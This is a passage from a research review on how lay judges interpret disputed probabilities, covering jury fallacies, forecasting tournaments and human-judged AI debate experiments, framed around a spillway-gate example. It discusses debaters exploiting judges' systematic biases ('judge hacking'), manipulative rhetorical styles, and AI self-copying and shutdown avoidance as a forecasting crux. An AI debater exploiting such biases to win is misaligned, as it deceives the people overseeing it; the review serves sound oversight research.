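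Very short training may add little to what people gain from practice alone. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 people medical screening problems stated as natural frequencies. One group practised on plain text without feedback. Another saw the key words highlighted and a third watched a 32-second animation, and both were told whether each answer was right.

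All the groups improved, and neither kind of training had a consistent advantage over plain practice. For example, among people who had to interpret a positive test result, those who practised on plain text rose from 34.9% correct to 59.9%, and still scored 58.5% eight to ten days later. Those who watched the animation rose from 48.8% to 70.8%, then fell to 65.5% at the later test. The tests before and after practice used the same four problems, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with them.

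A few practice problems and an hour spent learning to draw the counts could therefore help a debate judge. But the problems in these studies supplied the relevant group and reliable numbers, so they did not teach people to notice when a debater has counted the wrong gates, which is the skill a judge needs most in the spillway dispute.

### The formats compared

| Format | Effect helped | Strength of evidence | Known harm |
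|---|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | Credibility after a surprise, compared with "unlikely" | Good, from several experiments | Readers supply their own reference class |
| Percentage with its class | Understanding | Good for the problem, limited for the cure | A debater can choose a favourable class |
| Natural frequencies | Reasoning | Strong (4% to 24% correct) | Can make a frightening event seem more likely |
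| Full icon array | Reasoning, and probably understanding | Strong for visual aids in general (24% to 47% when added to counts) | Prior beliefs may affect the reading; showing only the failures exaggerates the chance |
| Both framings | Probably fairer grading after the outcome | Indirect | None found in these studies |
| Word alone | Credibility when the unlikely event does not happen | Two experiments | Often misunderstood; loses most credibility after a surprise |
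| Number followed by a word | Understanding, compared with a word alone | Limited | No clear advantage over the number alone |
| Range | Shows that the evidence is thin | Mixed for understanding and credibility | May make the chance seem larger or more worrying |

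## Juries and forecasters who heard both sides of a disputed probability

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody argued about the probability. Criminal trials and forecasting tournaments are closer to debate, because people with opposing views argue over a probability. But jurors return a yes-or-no verdict instead of choosing between two numbers, and tournament forecasters are skilled people who try to persuade each other, with no lay judge to decide who won.

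### Two ways to misread a DNA match

Suppose police find a partial DNA profile at a crime scene and a suspect matches it. One person in 1,000 would match by chance, and 200,000 people in the city could have left the sample.

A prosecutor might argue that an innocent person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, so there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the suspect is innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent suspect would match with the chance that a matching suspect is innocent. A defence lawyer might reply that about 200 other people in the city would match too, so the match proves almost nothing. This is the defence fallacy, which overlooks that the test has ruled out nearly everyone else in the city and that the police may have had other reasons to suspect this person.

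The correct answer depends on those other reasons. If the guilty person is certain to match, the match multiplies the odds of guilt by 1,000:

| Chance of guilt before the DNA test | Chance of guilt after the match |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 (no other evidence) | 0.5% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

The prosecutor's figure of 99.9% is right only in the last row, where the suspect was already as likely to be guilty as innocent. The defence lawyer would wrongly leave the chance of guilt unchanged in every row.

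The table also assumes that the laboratory makes no mistakes. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) uses a fuller calculation that includes laboratory errors and planted evidence. If the laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly reporting a match, a suspect whose chance of guilt was 1% before the test has a 48% chance after a reported match, not 91%. A prosecutor could therefore mislead a jury by quoting the 1 in 1,000 figure accurately without mentioning laboratory errors.

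### When advocates argue for the fallacies

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) first tested whether wording alone could produce these errors. They gave 144 students a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's ski mask. The hair of 2% of people would also match. Some students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, and 22.2% of this group put the chance of guilt at exactly 98%, the answer the prosecutor's fallacy gives. Other students read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 4.2% of this group answered 98%. The average estimate of guilt was 72% with the first wording and 53% with the second.

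In a second experiment, 73 students considered a case in which a killer had left blood of a type found in 1% of people. A detective thought there was a 10% chance that a man with a bandage was guilty, and the man then turned out to have the same blood type. The students read an argument that he was 99% likely to be guilty (the prosecutor's fallacy) and an argument that the blood evidence had little relevance (the defence fallacy).

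The defence argument was judged correct by 68.5% of the students and the prosecution argument by 28.8%. Only 22% recognised that both were wrong, and 19% accepted both, although they contradict each other. By Bayes' theorem, the detective's estimate should have risen from 10% to 92%. After reading both arguments, students gave an average estimate of 29% if they had read the prosecution's first and 20% if they had read the defence's first.

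Two misleading arguments therefore did not cancel each other out. This is a warning for debate, but the experiment lacked the rebuttals and the advocate for the right answer that are supposed to make debate work. In the spillway dispute, by contrast, Debater B has the right answer and can explain what is wrong with A's argument.

A bad argument may still help a debater more than a correction would. Thompson and Schumann suggest that a lawyer who fears the prosecutor's fallacy "might do well to fight fallacy with fallacy", though they warn that jurors may then ignore good evidence. If training rewards AI debaters only for winning, they could learn the same tactic.

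Later research found that both errors are common among adults outside universities. Thompson and Newman gave 541 Americans a sexual assault case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence. Afterwards, 63.6% accepted at least one statement that misread the expert's evidence as the chance that the DNA or print came from the suspect, the same confusion that underlies the prosecutor's fallacy. Nearly half (49.1%) thought the statement of the defence fallacy was correct. On average, participants rated their understanding at 6 out of 7.

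| Errors accepted | Share who voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Misread the evidence as the chance that the suspect was the source | 32% |
| Defence fallacy | 3% |
| Both | 5% |
| Neither | 15% |

The table does not prove that the errors caused the verdicts, because people who already thought the suspect guilty may have been more willing to accept a statement that favoured the prosecution. But people who accepted both errors voted much like those who accepted only the defence fallacy, which fits the earlier finding that the defence argument is more persuasive.

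Most participants in this research decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Thompson and Schumann did not know whether deliberation would expose the fallacies or lead jurors to adopt the more persuasive one. A debate judge who works alone would have no fellow judges who might correct a fallacy.

### Opposing experts and cross-examination

An opposing expert can greatly change a verdict. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock robbery trial. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the forensic statistics centre that funded the study, gives these results:

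| Evidence heard | Share who voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution's fingerprint expert only | 76% |
| Same, plus a defence expert who said the method is subjective | 58% |
| Same, plus a defence expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Same, plus a defence expert who said the print was not the defendant's | 32% |

Disputing this particular print had more effect than giving a general warning about the method. If judges in the spillway debate respond the same way, B should say that A counted 800 gates with the wrong hoist rather than warn that statistics can mislead.

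However, the study measured persuasion rather than accuracy. Jurors had no way to find out whose fingerprint it was, so a mistaken defence expert could have lowered the conviction rate just as much as a correct one. Jurors who were strongly averse to acquitting a guilty person were less likely to side with the defence expert, except when that expert said the print was not the defendant's. A judge in the spillway debate who fears floods more than wasted repairs might similarly resist good evidence for a low probability. Neither expert gave a probability, so the study cannot show whether an opposing expert would correct the fallacies.

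Cross-examination seems less reliable than an opposing expert. CSAFE describes the results of cross-examining forensic experts as mixed. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, the expert admitted under cross-examination that a coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence could incriminate an innocent person, and that the statistic covered only coincidence. Many participants still misread the evidence, but every version of the experiment included cross-examination, so it could not measure how much cross-examination helped. A lawyer's questions may leave the jury to work out why an admission matters, while an opposing expert or debater can explain it.

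### Match probabilities, likelihood ratios and words

Forensic experts can state the strength of a match in several ways. A random match probability gives the chance that a randomly chosen person would match, for example 1 in 1,000. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. The evidence might be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect left the sample than if someone else did. A verbal scale replaces the ratio with a phrase such as "strong support".

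The spillway records also give a likelihood ratio. The old hoist was on 60% of the gates that failed and 15.6% of those that held, a ratio of about 3.9. A judge who mistakes this for the odds of failure will put the chance of failure at 79%. The judge has to multiply the ratio by the odds of failure without considering the hoist, 1 to 9 across all the gates, which gives B's 30%.

Thompson and Newman compared the three formats using moderate evidence (1 in 100, a ratio of 100, or "moderate support") and very strong evidence (1 in a million, a ratio of a million, or "very strong support"). Verdicts depended on the strength of DNA evidence in every format, but on the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a match probability. People seem to have judged the number partly by their existing views of that kind of evidence. A judge who trusts computer simulations more than maintenance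 logs might likewise treat the same probability differently depending on its source.

Words produced fewer misreadings than numbers. Among people who received a likelihood ratio, 85.6% accepted at least one statement that confused the strength of the match with the chance that the suspect was the source, compared with 78.4% of those who received match probabilities and 26.1% of those who received words. But those statements contained numbers that the expert had never given the verbal group, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of words. Participants also tended to accept whichever false statement sounded most like the expert's testimony.

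Describing incriminating evidence as weak can make jurors count it in the defendant's favour. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes an experiment in which a likelihood ratio of 4.5 made mock jurors think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty. When the expert called the same evidence "weak or limited", more than half thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. The hoist's ratio of 3.9 is similar, so B should avoid describing it as weak support. Jurors also found ratios of 450 and 495,000 similarly incriminating, although the second is more than 1,000 times as large.

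Explaining likelihood ratios to jurors has not solved the problem. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people video testimony with or without an explanation for *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* They calculated the ratio each person had effectively used by dividing the person's odds of guilt after the testimony by their odds before it. People who heard the explanation were slightly more likely to use the stated ratio, but no less likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* and concluded that the research does not yet show which format is best.

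The answer sheet affects the results. Thompson and Newman asked some people to mark the chance of guilt on a scale from impossible to certain, mostly in tenfold steps. Others had to write how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse. People who used the scale treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were between 10 and 100, while those who wrote their own odds typically treated it as if the ratio were 1.5. The choice of answer sheet could therefore make judges in a debate experiment look stubborn or responsive.

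### Accepting 80% but refusing to act on it

Jurors sometimes understand a probability and still won't base a verdict on it. In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells gave mock jurors a civil case about a woman's dog killed by a bus, which belonged to either the Blue Bus Company or a rival with grey buses. In one version, tyre tracks made it more likely that the bus was Blue Bus's. Seok and Kim, in a Korean study of the same effect, report that these jurors put the chance that a Blue Bus vehicle was responsible at about 70% on average, with most saying about 80% and a few saying 50%. A civil verdict requires a probability of just over 50%, but only about 20% of the jurors found the company liable.

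Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) note in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* that people find the bus company liable more readily when the evidence itself is 80% reliable, such as a witness who identifies buses correctly four times in five. Their estimates of the chance that the company was responsible stay about the same.

Wells's explanation is that jurors want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. A witness's statement that the bus was blue would be false if a grey bus hit the dog, whereas the fact that Blue Bus runs 80% of the buses in town would be true either way. In another version of the case, jurors were more willing to find against the company when an official who had studied the tyre tracks said he believed a Blue Bus vehicle was responsible. His opinion added no new measurement, but it would be wrong if the bus was grey. Niedermeier and colleagues instead proposed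 that jurors hold back when they can easily imagine that the other company's bus hit the dog.

Jurors may also have a good reason for their reluctance. Suppose Blue Bus runs 80% of the buses and causes 80% of the unexplained accidents. A court that relied on that figure alone would make Blue Bus pay for all of those accidents, while its rival, the grey company, paid for none. This would produce fewer wrong verdicts than always blaming the grey company, but it would be unfair and would give the grey company little reason to drive carefully. Thompson and Schumann noted in 1987 that American courts almost always rejected such bare statistics, while most admitted statistics about how common a matching trait is.

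The judge in the spillway debate does not have to blame anyone, so the argument from fairness mostly does not apply. Wells's explanation still could, because B's record of 60 failures among 200 gates would be the same whether or not this gate fails. A judge might therefore accept B's 30% and still refuse to order the repair because nobody has shown that this particular gate is faulty, even though the repair is worth buying at any chance of failure above 20%.

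### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally read another team's arguments. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

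The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views." The median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

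Karger and colleagues suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect the results to embarrass them soon. A debater has even less reason to change position, because the game assigns it a side. That unwillingness matters less in debate, where B has to convince only the judge, not A. A lay judge who starts without a settled view may also be easier to persuade than a superforecaster, but the judge's new view is not necessarily more accurate. If months of argument produced nothing that well-informed opponents found decisive, a judge who changes sides after an hour may have responded to the speaker's skill rather than to strong evidence.

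The tournament also rewarded forecasters for arguments that made someone else more accurate, even if that person moved further from the forecaster's own number, whereas a debater gains only by winning. Forecasters therefore had a better reason to be helpful than debaters do, but they still did not agree.

Track records have not settled the matter since. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models went on to reach:

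| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. They are probably not independent, because general improvements in language models raise scores on all three tests. Also, the evidence is about how fast AI improves, and someone can expect fast progress without expecting extinction.

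### Looking for a fact that would settle the dispute

The institute later ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who published the results in 2024, recruited 22 people with strong views about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in the concerned group, who were experts in the field, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, who were mainly superforecasters. Again, neither group moved much towards the other.

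This time, the participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

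The spillway debate could have a much better crux. Suppose A and B agree that the gate has a 50% chance of failing if its chain is cracked and 5% if the chain is sound. A's estimate of 10% then implies an 11% chance that the chain is cracked, and B's 30% implies a 56% chance. Inspecting the chain would bring them to the same estimate, whatever the result. A judge could ask both debaters what evidence would change their estimates, since a debater who can't name any has given the judge little to check. But the AI-risk groups found no question that would settle most of their disagreement by 2030, even though they were cooperating.

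Some of that disagreement was about the time frame and what counts as a disaster. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance of extinction, severe population decline or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. A judge who heard only the figures for 2100 would have missed how close the groups were on this broader question. The spillway debaters could hide agreement in the same way if both expected the hoist to fail within ten years but argued only about one season.

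Averaging also works badly when the numbers are this far apart. The midpoint between 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which is half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. A lay judge who splits the difference may not notice that the choice of average changes the answer about sixfold.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check in time

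Forecasters could not wait until 2100 to be paid, so for its long-range questions the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock had proposed in 2021. Forecasters predict the median estimate of another group of skilled forecasters and earn more the closer they come. If both groups study the evidence carefully and neither knows the other's answer, each person's best guess about the other group should be close to their own best estimate of the probability. In an experiment on questions whose outcomes became known, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the outcomes.

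Suppose two groups of engineers estimate the chance that the dam will fail this century. An engineer who believes it is 30%, and expects the other group to notice the old hoist too, should answer 30%. But if she expects them to overlook it and say 10%, she earns more by answering 10%. The method therefore rewards accuracy only if forecasters expect the other group to be accurate.

Scoring people on how well they predict another group's forecast is also a poor way to learn what they believe when the groups hold known, opposing views. An AI-risk sceptic can score well by predicting that the concerned group will say 20%, without believing the risk is 20%. Organisers can reduce this problem by assigning people to groups at random and keeping the groups apart, but that is difficult if they also want the groups to debate.

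AI systems could make the problem worse. Two copies of the same model may predict each other almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes. If both count all 1,000 gates, both will say 10% and earn nearly full marks. Skilled human forecasters can share a mistake too, but they usually bring more varied training and experience. Predicting a lay judge's estimate would be an even less suitable target, because the debater would learn the errors the judge tends to make, such as finding defence arguments convincing and treating 450 and 495,000 as much the same.

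## What experiments with human judges of AI debates have measured

Human judges have decided debates about stories, health claims, scientific facts and detective mysteries. In each debate, the judge had to choose between a right answer, known to the experimenters, and a wrong one. These experiments show when an opponent helps a judge find a definite answer, and how a skilled debater can persuade the judge to reject it. They are less informative about the spillway dispute, in which the judge must choose between two probabilities.

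### Answers hidden in a story

The first clear successes came from reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Only the debaters can read the story, so the judge depends on the passages they quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, skilled people played the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models played the debaters, and human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates.

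An opponent helps because, when a judge hears only one consultant and it quotes nothing against its own answer, the judge cannot tell whether the story contains no such evidence or the consultant is hiding it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 52% of the mistakes in consultancies involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The mistakes in debates had other causes. In 29% of them, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and in 25% the judge ended the debate after one round. Khan and colleagues blame most of the mistakes in their debates on the debater with the right answer, who often chose poor quotations.

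Debater B could quote the spillway records in the same way, and would probably expose a debater who hid the 60 failures among old-hoist gates. But quotes from the records can't settle which gates to count in the way that a passage from a story can settle what a character did.

### Claims on which judges already have opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each claim was either true or false. The judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned one copy of GPT-4o (a consultancy) or two (a debate) over three rounds, and then answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers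 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was large in the mainstream group, but the smaller advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. Consultancy failed mainly because a lone consultant could talk people out of a correct answer. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, only 49.3% of the judges who had started out right kept the right answer. In the published version of the paper, which adds claims about climate change, debate beat consultancy by 4–10%.

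Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Both scores are still poor, since always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges were right in 70.1% of debates, so reporting 70% confidence every time would have scored 0.21. They did worse than that because they were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

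The answer form may have made the scores look worse than they should. Judges chose "true" or "false" and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Someone who chooses "true" with a confidence of 20 probably means "I'm not very sure". If the 20 were read as a probability, it would mean the judge thought "false" was four times as likely as "true", but a judge who thought that would have chosen "false".

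### Judges who know which answer the AI favours

The consultants in these experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed them would be right only about half the time. A real AI system may be right far more often, in which case a judge would find it much harder to do better than by always trusting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people in this situation in *Confirmation Bias*, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

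In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5. Half also read an argument the model wrote for each possible answer, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 69% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

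The main study shows how people check an answer they already expect to be right, although it involved no debate. Each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions. They used a slider to show how likely they thought each option was to be correct, first on their own, then after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right, and its accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to check, but these did not help, and the two groups finished at 73% and 74%.

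The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This reasoning would be especially misleading in the spillway dispute. A judge who knows that a respected AI forecaster favours 10% could search the maintenance records without finding a document that contradicts that estimate, because a single failure, or a single season without one, is compatible with almost any probability.

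Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges beat letting a leading model argue for the answer it considers right. They tested debates with only one turn per side, and longer debates might do better.

### Debates about unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate can help even when neither side hides a document. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. One was supersonic aviation. People who think that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

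About half of the judges began with the false general belief. Each judge chose between one true and one false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, the share fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that chance could easily explain.

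The rise is encouraging, but the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differed by only nine points. Random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is only 7.6 points better than chance. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related fact that the debate had not covered, and 58.4% of them were right, which is not significantly better than chance.

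More confident judges were right somewhat more often. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from this debate experiment with those from another in which people later discussed the case. After the debate, 61.3% of the pooled judges were right, compared with 75% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. Someone supervising an AI system could therefore get more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of the verdicts. If the ratings meant percentages, even the judges who reported at least 85 were overconfident.

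### Manipulating the verdict with style

In the detective experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had the same facts but disagreed about what they meant. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the spillway dispute. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, said who they thought was guilty, and earned a bonus if they were right.

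In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Some versions put favourable information early to anchor the judge's view. Others were longer, used unnecessary jargon or contained a logical fallacy. The manipulation helped the true side in some debates and the false side in others, so its effect can be separated from the effect of being right.

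Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer arguments, but each style had too few judges to establish that it had an effect on its own or to rank the styles.

The 8.6 points overstate the effect of average rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. But training also rewards whatever wins, so the result may be a reasonable guide to the rhetoric a trained debater could find. The experiment does not show that training would produce these styles, because the experimenters told the models to use them.

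Only 30% of the judges asked could say which side had used the manipulation. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of those who could not. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. People who reason well may be more likely to mention physical evidence, so telling judges to look for it might not improve their accuracy as much.

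Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may just have been easier.

A spillway debater could use all four styles to argue for a number. A could open with the failure rate for all 1,000 gates, so that 10% becomes the judge's starting point, and then describe the hoist in engineering terms that add nothing. The confidence heuristic would give A a further advantage. These judges were choosing between two people, so their choices don't show whether an early number would move a judge's probability by more or less than 8.6 points.

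### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning debates by exploiting the judge's biases. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warned in 2019, before the term existed, that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, as a player might in a computer game.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain that random errors should cancel out over many rounds of training, because the honest debater still wins more often than it loses. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a debater that finds one can use it repeatedly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies such errors as a weak point in both the UK AI Security Institute's plans for debate and Anthropic's research agenda. Common misreadings of a probability, such as taking a 10% chance as a share of the season, are systematic errors.

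Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the argument in detail in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and what matters is how the judge performs on the worst claims a debater can reach. A judge's average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide. For example, if a judge gets 95% of small claims right, a debate raises ten such claims and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that the judge is wrong about at least one. A dishonest debater that can recognise that claim will make the whole debate depend on it.

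Voudouris also presented the problem in London in March, and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports the finding that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. Training experiments have so far used AI judges. Carro and colleagues describe one in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method of training on AI feedback. A judge may therefore be harder to fool when debate is used, but still not safe to rely on.

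### Juries of several judges

Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a possible defence. A trick that works on one judge may fail on others, so a debater would need an argument that fools most of them. This works only if the jurors make different mistakes, because jurors who share a bias will vote for the same wrong answer.

In the rain surveys, about two-thirds of New Yorkers correctly understood a 30% chance of rain. If three New Yorkers judged independently, at least two would be right 74% of the time. In a city where only 30% of people understood it, that would fall to 22%, and the majority of a larger jury would be right even less often. Someone choosing a jury for the spillway should therefore look for people who read probabilities in different ways, including some who have shown that they read them correctly.

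Carro and colleagues tested human juries in two ways, first by combining individual verdicts into majority votes. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident members more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. Most of this improvement probably came from the debate, because individuals were right 61.3% of the time after it, so combining their verdicts added about one point, or about four with weighting.

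Groups of two to four people also discussed the case for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In discussions between one person and two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the gain was not significant.

AI juries gave clearer evidence that diversity matters. When three copies of one model discussed a case, members in the minority gave up a correct view 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In juries made up of different models with different assigned backgrounds, those rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. Discussion also raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment could not separate the effect of different models from that of different backgrounds, and Carro and colleagues did not test whether diverse juries also do better when they vote without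 discussion.

### AI models in place of human judges

AI models would give most of the verdicts in training. Buhl and colleagues point out that systematic errors could therefore enter through the human judgments or through the model's imitation of them.

AI judges can be as accurate as people without making all the same mistakes. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates and people in 70.1%, but they gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. They would have agreed 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so they shared some errors, but far from all. Giving GPT-4o the background and beliefs of a human participant raised its accuracy to up to 78.5%, but it did not agree with people more often in debates.

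The results of other comparisons vary by model and task. Human judges did better than AI judges on Khan and colleagues' stories. On the scientific facts, debate helped human judges, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on tasks with checkable answers and found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

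*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 logic debates that an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly explained the flaw in the other side's argument. In another 12 debates, about common misconceptions, half of the wrong verdicts involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer. A question about the gate's chance of failure that doesn't specify a reference class would let a debater do the same.

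AI judges may also disagree with each other. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the researchers decided not to rely on it. These results come from particular models, several of them now old, so a designer who wants to replace human judges would have to test the current model directly on debates about probabilities.

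### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked human judges to settle an AI debate whose correct answer was a probability. The survey of earlier debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, from October 2026, describes none, and none turned up that used forecasting questions. The existing experiments all ask for a different kind of answer:

| Study | What the judge chose between | How the experimenters knew the answer |
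|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Two answers to a question about a story | The text of the story |
| Rahman and colleagues | True and false | Experts had checked the claim |
| Recchia and colleagues | Two answers about law, surgery or Lojban | Experts had checked the answer |
| Carro and colleagues | A true and a false statement | The researchers wrote both statements |
| Liu and colleagues | Two suspects | The author's solution to the mystery |

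Several of these studies recorded judges' confidence, which measures how sure a judge is of a verdict, not how well they understand the probability of an event. A judge with perfectly calibrated confidence in the COVID-19 experiment might still think that a 30% chance that the gate will fail means it will hold, or that it will be stuck for 30% of the season. Questions about masks or suspects would not reveal these misunderstandings.

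A vote between two answers also doesn't show how far off a judge's estimate is. A judge who thinks the gate has a 21% chance of failing would vote for B, because 21% is closer to B than to A. A judge who thinks the chance is 60% would also vote for B. Both votes count as correct, although the first estimate is nine points too low and the second is thirty points too high.

A first experiment could adapt the hidden-story design. The debaters would see the records of all 1,000 gates, and the judge would see only what they quoted. The judge would then write down the gate's chance of failing and, separately, how sure they were that B's answer was better than A's. Half of the judges would hear a single consultant instead of a debate. If the question named the old-hoist gates as the reference class, the correct answer would be 30%, and the experimenters could measure each judge's error. A second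 version would not name the class, to test whether an opponent can stop A from winning with the wrong one.

This design would leave out disputes in which no table contains the answer. For those, experimenters could use forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known but which are new to the judges and debaters. They would need many such questions. If every gate had a 30% chance of failing, B's Brier score would be better than A's by an average of 0.04 per gate, but the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. It would take about 84 independent gates for B's expected lead to reach two standard errors, and more if the experiment also had to measure how much the debate helped the judges.

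## What to ask the judge, and how to reward the debaters

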